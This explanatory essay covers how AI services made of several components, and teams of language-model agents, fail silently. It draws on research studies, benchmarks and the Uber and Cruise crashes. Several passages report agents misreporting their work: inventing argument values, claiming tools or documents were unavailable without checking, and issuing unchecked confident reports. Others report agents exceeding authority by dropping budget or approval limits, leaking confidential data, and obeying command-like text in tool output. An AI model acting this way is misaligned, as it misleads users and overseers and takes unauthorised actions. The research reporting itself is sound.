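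Both effects appeared. With an entirely correct history, smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even for the very large models. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. It happens because a language model predicts a likely continuation of the text, and another wrong sum is a likely continuation of a run of wrong sums.

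Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, means that errors are not independent. It doesn't make an error-free run less likely, because it begins only after the first error, but it does make recovery harder. A service that could otherwise have noticed and corrected a wrong date is more likely to add a second mistake. Agents that read one another's messages can amplify errors in a similar way.

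Models that reason before answering did much better. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 did not fall even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because they reasoned about the new turn without referring back to their earlier answers. Reasoning also lengthened the chain that a model could handle in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add up more than six words at once with 80% accuracy. Among the reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

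These lengths don't carry over to real services, because adding numbers is much simpler than running errands, where the number of steps varies and several plans may be right. The researchers did find signs of self-conditioning in more realistic tests, such as simulated shopping and household tasks. For models that don't reason first, instructions to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Removing earlier turns from the input reduced it, but a service like Ana's needs some of those turns. The harness that deletes a wrong date from the history may also delete her remark that Priya doesn't work on Thursdays.

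## How can every component work as designed and the service still fail?

A component test gives one component an input and compares its output with what its engineers intended. It can't find a fault in the assumptions built into two components about each other, or in a rule that applies only to their combined actions. These faults often cause a silent failure, in which the result is wrong but no component signals an error. For example, when Ana's assistant moved her meeting to the wrong day, the calendar and messaging programs both reported success.

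### Units that disagree only around a loop

In Heng's example of mismatched meaning, three agents work on the same steel beam, and each records the beam's length in a different unit. An inch is 25.4 millimetres, but the fabrication agent's converter uses 25.

| Step | Calculation | Result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design converts metres to millimetres | 1 × 1,000 | 1,000 mm | 1,000 mm |
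| Fabrication converts millimetres to inches | 1,000 ÷ 25 | 40 in | 39.37 in |
| Cost converts inches to metres | 40 × 0.0254 | 1.016 m | 1 m |

Forty inches is an ordinary length for a beam, so a check for implausible values passes. A round-trip test at this interface can also pass, because if the fabrication agent converts 40 inches back with the same factor, it gets the 1,000 millimetres it received. The error shows only when someone compares the output of the third conversion with the input to the first. If the agents repeat the cycle ten times, starting each time from the last result, the beam ends up 17% too long.

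A set of reversible conversions is consistent exactly when every loop through them returns the starting value. Engineers don't have to test every loop. They can start with a value at one component, convert it along just enough connections to reach all the others, and then compare values across each remaining connection. In a connected network this takes

connections − components + 1

comparisons, which is one for the three beam agents and six for five components that all exchange data with one another. Heng planted 600 errors in artificial networks to illustrate this. Checks on single components or pairs found none of them, checks on loops of up to six connections found 66%, and the full procedure found all of them, as the mathematics guarantees.

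Names cause the same trouble as units, and they are harder to check because no conversion table exists. Heng examined the output of programs that match categories across seven vocabularies for organising conferences. A program might link "author" in one vocabulary to "writer" in a second, and "writer" to "author of a paper" in a third. If another link leads back to the first vocabulary, the chain can merge two categories that the first vocabulary keeps separate. In 23 of 45 sets of matches from 2018 to 2024, a chain merged two such categories even though no single pair of vocabularies showed a conflict. Heng treats these merges as warning signs because the reference answers are too incomplete to prove that each one is an error.

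In a follow-up experiment, a language model had to choose the right links in 40 tasks that contained such a hidden conflict. A single call that received all the candidate links left no conflicts. Separate calls that each handled one pair of vocabularies left hidden conflicts in 9 tasks, and a check on each pair never detected any. A check across the whole network removed the conflicts from all 9 tasks, but it deleted 47 links and lowered the overall accuracy score from 0.796 to 0.774. The single call scored 0.803. This favours a single model where the whole problem fits into its input, as it did here.

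Components can also agree in pairs but conflict as a group, even when none of them converts anything. Suppose Ana's agent and Ben's agree that the two should be in the office on the same day, and Ben's agent and Priya's agree on the same rule for Ben and Priya. Ana and Priya share a desk, so their agents agree that they should come in on different days. Each pair can satisfy its own rule, but no timetable satisfies all three rules. This can happen only when the agreements form a loop. Checking each pair is enough when the components form a chain, or when every agent deals only with an orchestrator that holds the shared timetable.

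### A limit that no component enforces

Some rules apply to a group of components, but no single component is responsible for enforcing them. Suppose Ana has 300 euros for a trip. One agent books the train, another books the hotel, and each checks that its own booking costs less than 300 euros. If each spends 180 euros, both checks pass and the trip costs 360.

Heng studied this problem with TeamBench, a set of tasks for teams of language-model agents. A Planner writes the plan, an Executor runs commands and a Verifier checks the result. In one task, the whole team could run commands at most 20 times. Heng gave this task to teams built on gpt-6-sol, five times under each of three arrangements.

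| Arrangement | Runs that exceeded the limit | Commands issued |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Team that received the live count | 4 of 5 | Median of 29 |
| Software that refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 | Exactly 20 |

Five runs with one model is a very small sample, and four failures in five are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. The zero in the last row doesn't depend on sample size, because the software made a 21st command impossible. In the middle row, the live count more than halved the number of commands, so the agents evidently used it. They still exceeded the limit in most runs, which missing context can't explain.

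Blocking the extra commands didn't seem to hurt the work. Teams earned 87% of the available partial credit with blocking and 86% without it. Fixed quotas of 14 commands for the Executor and 6 for the Verifier also kept every run within the limit. Giving the whole task to a single agent did too, but Heng includes it only as a reference point because it differed from the teams in more than one way.

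In an earlier round of the study, Heng had added software to enforce the limit, but it made no difference to the results. The software counted entries in an internal record, which the task already kept within bounds. The grader instead counted shell commands, and the teams issued 22 to 67 of them. The software worked as written and would have passed a test on its own.

A fact can also change after a component has checked it. Heng tested this in the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, where an assistant controls a phone company's records and a simulated customer controls the phone. In some tasks, Heng secretly undid a change that the assistant had already made. Agents whose software checked the company's rules before each action almost never noticed, and they earned an average reward of 0.07 out of 1. In other tasks, a figure changed after the agent read it but before it acted. The same agents acted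 on the old figure in all 10 runs, and τ²-bench gave them full marks because its grader doesn't check for this error. A silent failure can therefore go undetected in tests of the whole service as well as in tests of its parts. Heng created these situations deliberately, so the results don't show how often they arise in practice.

### A pedestrian without a past

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

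The system's perception component combined data from radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The prediction component estimated where each object would go next. The planning component steered and braked to avoid objects whose predicted paths crossed the car's.

The prediction component relied on an object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. But whenever the perception component changed an object's class, as it did repeatedly with the woman, the prediction component discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new.

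| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
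| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The sensors had measured her positions over those seconds, which formed a line across the road towards the car's lane, but the prediction component kept losing them. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. To predict that such a pedestrian would cross, it had to classify her as a pedestrian continuously.

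The lost time mattered because the car needed roughly 135 feet to stop from 44 mph within Uber's own limits on braking. It was still about 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, but only about 70 feet away when the system recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before the crash.

A fourth component then delayed the response further. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so in an emergency the system held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. By the end of that second, the car could not avoid a crash within its braking limits, and in that case the system was designed to slow down only gradually. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off while the automated system was driving, partly because the two systems'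 radars interfered with each other.

The design therefore depended on the operator, who spent five of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Not everything worked as intended, since the perception component misjudged what it detected and the operator wasn't watching. But the components worked as designed when they discarded the positions, delayed the brakes and left the operator without an alert.

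Uber later changed most of these design choices. Its updated system kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and considered that a person might be trying to cross away from a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second delay, made the car brake hard even when that could only soften a crash, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It put two people in each car and limited tests to 25 mph. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the newer software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. Because the simulation included several changes at once, it can't show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

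### A car that pulled over after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then set off again and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and filed a redacted version of its analysis with a Californian regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combines the analysis with the other published material into one timeline and points instead to "functional insufficiencies", an engineering term for designs that run as specified but can't handle a situation they encounter.

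The first gap appeared before either collision. The taxi tracked both the woman and the other car, a Nissan, and 4.8 seconds before the taxi's own impact, their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But the planning component compared each path only with the taxi's route, not with the other path, so it did not predict that the woman would land in front of the taxi.

After a crash, a separate collision component decided whether the car should pull over to clear the road or stay where it was. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on who was involved, which part of the car had been hit and how severe the impact seemed. In many cases the car would pull over. This is sensible after a scrape along the side, because a stationary car in traffic is a hazard.

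To locate the impact, the collision component used the object's tracked position just before contact. The woman was lying close to the front of the taxi, where its body blocked most of the lidar's view. Only her raised leg was visible to the lidar, according to a passage from Exponent's analysis quoted by The Autopian. The tracked position was therefore wrong, so the component classified the collision as a side impact and the taxi pulled over. Cruise acknowledged that a map error also contributed, because the map didn't show that the taxi was already in the outermost lane.

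The taxi set off again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Several parts of the system had evidence that something was wrong, but no part could combine that evidence.

| Component | Evidence it had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Object tracking | A pedestrian in the next lane, hit by a car 2.9 seconds earlier | Her position once she was in front of the taxi |
| Collision detection | An impact and an inaccurate position | The fact that she was under the car |
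| Left-hand camera | Her feet and lower legs, throughout | A component that recognised them as a person |
| Wheel-speed monitoring | One wheel turning faster than the others | The reason for the difference |
| Remote staff | Live video, within about five seconds of the impact | A chance to decide before the taxi moved |

The wheel-speed monitor eventually stopped the taxi. It correctly detected a problem with the car's movement, and the response to that problem happened to be the right one. Without the monitor, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

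This accident resembles Uber's, since both systems lost track of a person they had already detected, but the mechanism differed. The Cruise system also classified the woman only intermittently in the last two seconds before impact. Exponent found that this played no part in the decision to pull over, because the collision component treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. A better classifier alone would therefore not have changed that decision. Outsiders can't check this finding in detail, because the published analysis omits much of the technical material.

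Koopman and Exponent judge the first impact differently. Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Koopman stresses that the taxi could have avoided her entirely by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. They agree about the second movement, since Exponent accepts that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and stayed put to investigate.

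Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. The company said that the taxi would have remained stationary with the updated software. It also estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so ordinary road testing would rarely produce one. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that after hitting a pedestrian, the car should wait until a remote operator confirms that it may move. This remedy doesn't depend on the car interpreting the collision correctly. Some cars would block traffic for longer after minor collisions, but that seems a small drawback here.

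### Why a better component can make a service worse

Uber's engineers added the one-second braking delay because another component sometimes detected hazards that didn't exist. Combined services contain many such adjustments, each suited to the errors that an earlier component made at the time. If that component improves, the adjustment can become the main source of error.

In the beam example, suppose the cost agent's engineers notice that every length arrives 1.6% too long. They can't change the fabrication agent, so they multiply each length by 25/25.4, and the two errors cancel out. A year later, somebody finds the wrong factor in the fabrication agent and replaces 25 with 25.4. The fabrication agent is now right, but the cost agent still multiplies by 25/25.4, so a 1-metre beam comes out as 0.984 metres.

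Confidence scores create a less obvious dependence. Suppose Ana's assistant acts at once if the speech recogniser gives its transcript a score of at least 0.80, and otherwise asks her to confirm. Engineers chose 0.80 by testing the old recogniser. They then install a new one that makes 40% fewer mistakes but gives high scores more freely. In an invented sample of 1,000 requests, the results might look like this:

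| | Old recogniser | New recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Correct transcripts | 900 | 940 |
| Wrong transcripts | 100 | 60 |
| Correct transcripts that score at least 0.80 | 850 | 935 |
| Wrong transcripts that score at least 0.80 | 10 | 45 |
| Requests that the assistant asks about | 140 | 20 |

With the new recogniser, the assistant acts on 45 wrong transcripts instead of 10. At five seconds per question and ten minutes per wrong message, as before, the old version takes just under two hours of Ana's time over the 1,000 requests, and the new one takes about seven and a half. Yet both components pass their tests. The recogniser gets a better result than before, and the rule still correctly compares the score with 0.80. At first Ana may even prefer the new version, because it asks her far fewer questions.

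Choosing a new threshold using fresh examples could fix this, if the new scores still separate right transcripts from wrong ones. But the team that improves a recogniser may not know which other components use its scores, or what for. If a new recogniser gave lower scores instead, Ana would have to confirm almost everything.

Search components can fail in a similar way when engineers update a model but keep the old index. Many of these components use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The index stores each document's list. When a query arrives, the component computes the query's list and looks for the closest one in the index, often using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1.

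In a toy example of an update, a search model turns each text into a vector of two numbers. Ana searches her company's files for "annual leave". The old model gives her query the vector (0.8, 0.6), the holiday form (1, 0) and the canteen menu (0, 1). These vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries, which is 0.8 for the form and 0.6 for the menu. The new model rotates every vector by 90 degrees, changing (a, b) into (−b, a). If engineers also recompute the index with the new model, all the similarities stay the same and the form still comes first.

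If they update only the model that handles queries, Ana's query becomes (−0.6, 0.8) while the documents keep their old lists. The form now scores −0.6 and the menu 0.8, so the search returns the menu. Each model works well by itself. No program reports an error, because the new lists have the right length. A threshold on the score would not catch the problem, because the best score is still 0.8. Real embedding models use hundreds or thousands of numbers and differ in more complicated ways, but nothing ensures that two of them place the same text in the same position. Recomputing the index avoids the mismatch, but this takes time and money with many millions of documents, and the service must keep the two versions apart until it is done.

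New rules can have the same effect as new models. Heng simulated 200 purchasing projects in which software approved or refused actions based on a few recorded fields, such as the remaining budget. Partway through, the company introduced stricter rules, such as a special approval for hazardous materials. Across 40,000 checks, software that kept both its old rules and its old fields approved 3,961 actions it should have refused. Software that received the new rules but still read only the old fields approved nothing improper, but it blocked 2,618 legitimate actions because those fields didn't show whether anyone had given the special approval. Either problem could arise in 185 of the 200 projects. The second problem came from a correct update to one part of the service, because the new rules required a fact that the interface had never needed to carry.

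## Does a language model in charge of narrow components supply the missing context?

A language model that orchestrates narrow components can supply much of the context that fixed interfaces drop, as long as some component has the missing fact and the model looks for it. This is much of the appeal of rebuilding older assistants around language models, as Apple and Amazon have done with Siri AI and Alexa+. But orchestrators often fail to look for the missing fact, and they sometimes make up a plausible one instead.

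### What an orchestrator can add

Suppose Ana says, "Book the place where we had dinner with Priya for Friday at seven, and let Ben know." An older assistant would put "the place where we had dinner with Priya" into a restaurant slot and find no match. An orchestrator can work through the request without an engineer planning the steps in advance. It can search Ana's calendar for dinners with Priya, take the restaurant's name from the entry and pass it to the booking program. It can convert "Friday at seven" to the date format the program requires, and get Ben's email address from the address book before writing to him. If the calendar lists dinners with Priya at two restaurants, it can ask Ana which one she means.

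*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a 2026 report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, describes such an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and repeats. If the restaurant is full on Friday, the model can take that into account in its next plan. It also receives the results of all the calls in one input, so it can compare evidence from different components. No component in the pipeline that moved Ana's meeting to the wrong day could do this.

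Current models are fairly good at the first part of the job. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, concludes that they are good at choosing the right function for a single request. They do worse when they must keep track of a situation over several turns, decide whether to use a tool at all, or plan a long series of calls. Ana's dinner requires all three.

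### Wrong tools, invented values and misread results

A language model in charge of other tools usually picks one by its name and a short description, so it can easily confuse a tool that reserves tables with one that adds restaurants to a wish list. Albayaydh and colleagues report that failures generally become more common as the set of tools gets larger and more varied. The model can also choose the right tool but misunderstand what that tool needs. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) describe an agent in charge of Spotify that asked its supervisor for an account password when the task required an access token.

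Tools also require arguments that the user may not have mentioned. If the booking program needs the number of guests and Ana hasn't given one, the orchestrator should ask her or look for the answer. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a test, NoisyToolBench, in which models tended to make up plausible values instead. The test's developers attribute this to how language models learn, which is by predicting likely text, and "2" is a likely number of guests. The booking program can't tell that the value was made up, because 2 is a valid number, so the failure is silent.

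Translating between formats can go wrong even when all the facts are available. In another case from Ishfaq and Melo, one agent wrote a schedule for a program that runs jobs at set times. The hour field accepts a whole number from 0 to 23, but the agent entered a time in hours and minutes. A second agent, responsible for testing, should have checked the format first. An engineer building the interface by hand would have worked out this conversion once and tested it, whereas an orchestrator has to get it right each time.

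The orchestrator then has to interpret the result. If the booking program returns "pending" because the restaurant confirms reservations by hand, the orchestrator may misread that status and tell Ana that her table is booked. A test that checks only the call would miss this error, because the call and the program's response were both correct.

### Accepting what a component returns

An orchestrator can in principle check a doubtful answer by calling another tool, but agents seem to do this very rarely. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. Each agent had its own documents and tools and could reach the others only by message. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6.

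No agent in these runs fetched a document again or repeated a query to check another agent's factual claim, though agents did sometimes redo a calculation. One lead agent accepted text that another agent said it had copied from websites, then filed a report that claimed "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions". In another case, an agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched pages through the command line. Other agents tend to accept false reports like this and stop trying.

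The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the runs can't show how often unchecked claims cause harm in everyday services. But the models could have checked the claims, and the fact that none did in so many runs suggests that current models don't check unprompted.

The same problem affects chains of agents that share a goal. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* gives an example of a forecasting chain in which the later agents produced a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, found that runs with wrong results often finish without an error signal. Language models that judged the same failures afterwards disagreed about the cause. A component's output may also contain text worded like a command, which a language model may follow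 as if the user had written it.

### Losing context again by delegating

An orchestrator that hands part of the work to another language model creates a new interface, and the second model can use only the task details included in the message it receives. Suppose Ana wants a hotel in Lyon that costs at most 120 euros and accepts her dog. The orchestrator asks a travel agent program for "a hotel in Lyon, around 120 euros", which leaves out the dog and turns the limit into a rough target. The program may then follow the request correctly and still return a hotel that costs 128 euros and doesn't take dogs.

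Shekkizhar and colleagues observed changes of this kind when agents delegated work. The delegating agents dropped, narrowed or widened price ceilings, limits on contract renewals and approval requirements, which led to unauthorised actions. Lead agents also often submitted their work before the agents they had contacted could reply, and did so more often in larger teams.

In other runs, the lead agent never asked for the missing context. The legal scenarios gave it a directory of specialist agents, some of which held documents it needed. It usually wrote to the specialist who had a missing document if the task description said who that was, but otherwise it often contacted nobody. In an antitrust case, it reported that an expert's report and a sales spreadsheet had not been provided, although it had never contacted the agents in the directory that held them and would have supplied them on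 request. A client who reads only the final document can't tell this failure from one where the files don't exist.

### What tool-use tests measure

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) gives a model a request and a set of function descriptions. According to *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), it measures whether the model picks the right tool, writes the call in the correct format with accurate arguments, and makes no call when no tool fits. The 4,441 prompts used in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) also include conversations with simulated programs, some of which lack a function or parameter the task needs. For single calls, software compares the model's call with a reference call, so no human or language model has to judge it.

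A model's BFCL score depends partly on the format the harness has it use for tool calls. In August 2026, *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* tested this with 14 models and 309 BFCL entries. The models wrote their calls either in JSON (a structured text format) or as short programs. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra each scored 10.6 percentage points higher with programs. Five Anthropic models, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 5, gained between 0 and 6.5 points. But on requests that needed several calls at once, programs scored 14.1 points lower on average across all the models. A gap of a few points between two models on a leaderboard may therefore come from the format.

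Longer tasks leave more room for failure, as Kimi-K3's uneven results on E-Bench showed. τ²-bench lies between the two kinds of test. It uses whole customer-service conversations in which the assistant must follow company rules.

All of these tests leave out things that matter to someone like Ana. BFCL's reference calls rest on the assumption that the request determines the right call, but her requests often depend on her calendar or last week's conversations. BFCL's official score can also hide actions that break rules, so *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) reports rule violations beside it. In Heng's experiment with τ²-bench, agents acted on a figure that had changed since they read it and still got full marks. Shekkizhar and colleagues score conduct separately from the result because an agent can leak confidential data to obtain a correct document.

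### How teams of agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of failures in groups of language-model agents. The researchers collected 1,642 traces (complete records of runs) from seven frameworks for building such groups and sorted the failures into 14 types in three categories.

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
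| System design | About 44% | Repeating a step |
| Misalignment between agents | About 32% | Not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent's message |
| Verification | About 23.5% | Stopping too early, checking a result wrongly |

Other texts quote different shares, such as the 42%, 37% and 21% in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which are based on about 200 traces. Neither set of figures describes current models, since the 1,642 traces came from GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama. The shares also depend on which frameworks the researchers chose.

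Much of what is labelled "misalignment between agents" has causes other than missing context. Ishfaq and Melo examined 242 traces with this label and found 39 clear cases in which one agent had misjudged another's knowledge, goals or responsibilities. They had already excluded another 258 traces because the "other agent" only ran code, so there was nothing to misjudge. Their criteria were strict, and 217 of the 242 traces came from a single framework, MetaGPT. Even so, the 32% in the table is a poor estimate of how often failures occur because one agent lacks information about another's situation.

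The number of handoffs also seems to matter. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) reanalysed the same traces and found that in Magentic, one of the frameworks, runs with more handoffs were much more likely to contain a misalignment failure. The pattern was weaker in ChatDev, and the other three frameworks it examined had too little variation to tell. Harder tasks may need more handoffs, so the handoffs may not be the cause.

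Researchers have since applied the 14 failure types to newer models. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), wrong checking of results separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other type, appearing in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. Repeated steps were common in both groups (71% and 59%), so they may be a normal part of exploring a problem. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studied agents that can consult a stronger model. Their two main failures were wrong checking and ignoring the stronger model's advice.

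Two taxonomies from October 2026 cover situations that Cemri and colleagues didn't examine. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe 20 types of failure among agents that have private information and different employers, where a false claim may be a strategy instead of a mistake. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They analysed 3,211 debates between open-weight models that ended with a wrong answer, and found that agents failed to correct errors in 94.9% of them.

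That figure is less informative than it looks, because a debate that ends with the wrong answer has nearly always failed to correct something. Of 500 debates that ended with the right answer, 91.2% also contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. But the agents stuck to a wrong understanding of the question in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones. For a service like Ana's, this suggests that the most damaging early mistake is misunderstanding her request.

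### One agent or a team?

Splitting a task among several language models can add knowledge and checking, but it also splits the context. Kim, Gu and colleagues measured the overall effect in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025, extended in 2026). They combined five arrangements of agents, up to nine models and six sets of tasks into 260 configurations, all with the same tools, instructions and total reasoning budget. The newest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

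Ana's orchestrator, with its calendar and booking programs, is a single agent by their definition because one language model makes all the decisions. A team has several language models, arranged in one of four ways. In a centralised team, an orchestrator distributes the work and checks the results. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In the other two, the agents debate with one another, with or without an orchestrator.

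| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with a centralised team | Relative change with an independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

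The average effect of using a team was −0.3% across all tasks and arrangements, but individual effects ranged from +80.8% to −70.0%. Financial analysis gained because one agent could read company filings while another searched the news, and neither needed the other's results. In the Minecraft tasks, the steps depend on each other. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and finished. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory everyone could already see, and it used up its budget on messages.

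Arranging Ana's dinner is closer to the Minecraft tasks, because the booking depends on the restaurant's name and the message to Ben depends on the booking. Planning a trip might benefit more from a team, since one agent can compare trains while another compares hotels, at least until the agents have to share a budget.

Kim and colleagues also report how much each arrangement amplified errors. With a single agent at 1, they put the factor at 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These factors estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the traces, rather than how many more tasks the teams failed. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.0% for independent teams, about 1.2 times the single-agent rate, and 53.7% for centralised teams.

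In the researchers' own statistical model, error amplification was not a significant predictor of success (p = 0.658). It was significant only in combination with the single agent's success rate (p = 0.022), and that result was no longer significant after a correction for testing many factors at once. The data could hardly have settled whether amplification affects success, because the researchers used one amplification value per arrangement for all six sets of tasks. This makes its effect difficult to separate from everything else that differs between the five arrangements.

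The full model explains about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to. A much simpler model using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. The full model is better at ranking the arrangements, and it picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. The study also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents tend to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This fits the table fairly well, but the statistical evidence for it weakened after the same correction, and newer language models exceed 45% on more tasks.

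There is some direct evidence that an orchestrator preserves context. Kim and colleagues measured how often agents failed to use an earlier fact that the current step needed. The rate was 8.3% in centralised teams and 24.1% in independent ones, while single agents ranged from 15.8% to 25.2%. So collecting the findings in one place reduced these failures, even where it didn't raise the success rate.

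However, when the researchers mixed strong and weak models in centralised teams for web research, teams with strong workers did better than teams with a strong orchestrator in all three model families. If the workers miss a fact on a web page, the orchestrator has only their reports to go on.

### What a better model fixes

Better models make fewer errors from weak reasoning or careless writing. *MASLab* reported an extreme case of such errors in 2025. When the agent framework AgentVerse ran on Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small model, more than half of its failures on two of three data sets were answers in the wrong format. Stronger models probably make this mistake much less often. They should also be better at telling similar tools apart, converting dates and recognising that "pending" doesn't mean "booked".

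A model that can ask a question or check a claim may still not do so. GPT-5.6 Sol can surely fetch a document a second time, but Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent did so to check a claim. Training could change this, and so could a harness that requires a second source before an expensive action. Cemri and colleagues improved results by up to 15.6% by changing the design of the system but not the model.

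Some tasks benefit from combining a language model with separate programs. Albayaydh and colleagues trace the results on TravelPlanner, a test that asks for travel plans that meet many conditions. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan in 0.6% of cases, and stronger reasoning models did so in about 10%. The best combination of a model with programs that checked the conditions reached about 65%. These results are old, and current models would presumably do better alone. The checking programs helped because the request stated every condition, and they could not have enforced one that Ana had forgotten to mention.

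Improving the model cannot restore a fact that never reaches it, such as the speech recogniser's second reading of "Tuesday". Pitre and colleagues provide a rough comparison between supplying facts and adding more reasoning. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, giving the agents a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

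A language model doesn't have access to some facts because someone has chosen to keep them private, like the entries in Ben's calendar. A better model might think to ask whether Ben will be in the office on Thursday or joining by phone, but it would still have to rely on the reply.

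## What happened when companies rebuilt their assistants around language models?

Apple first showed a Siri rebuilt around language models in June 2024. It abandoned one version its engineers had working before releasing another in September 2026. Amazon announced its rebuilt assistant, Alexa+, in February 2025. Both companies' existing assistants handled simple commands through a speech pipeline and a router, so each company had to decide how much of the old service to keep.

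### Apple's first version

At its developer conference in June 2024, Apple presented the new Siri as part of Apple Intelligence, its name for a set of AI features. Some of what it showed, such as writing tools and typed requests to Siri, reached users, but two important abilities did not. The first was searching a user's own messages, emails and files by meaning, so that a person could ask for a podcast a friend had sent without remembering where the friend had sent it. The second was acting inside apps through "app intents", which are actions that developers make available to Siri. In a demonstration that combined the two, Siri took a driving licence number from a photograph and entered it in a form, according to SlashGear's *We Tried The New Siri Beta* (2026).

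Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, said a year later that a version with these abilities was working around the time of the conference. In TechRadar's *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (2025), he says Apple was very confident that it would release it by December 2024, or by spring at the latest. In March 2025, Apple postponed the features to 2026 without giving a reason, according to PYMNTS's *Apple's Siri*. Robby Walker, who ran Siri, reportedly called the delays "ugly", and Apple put Mike Rockwell, who had created its Vision Pro headset, in charge of Siri. Apple later paid $250 million to people who had bought iPhones for the new Siri, SlashGear reports.

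Bloomberg reported both Walker's remark and his estimate that the features worked properly between two-thirds and 80% of the time. The estimate is hard to interpret without knowing which requests it covers. But if requests fail independently, a user would get through five in a row without an error about 33% of the time at 80% reliability, and about 13% of the time at two-thirds. Those rates are poor for an assistant that sends messages and changes calendars.

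### Two accounts of the rebuild

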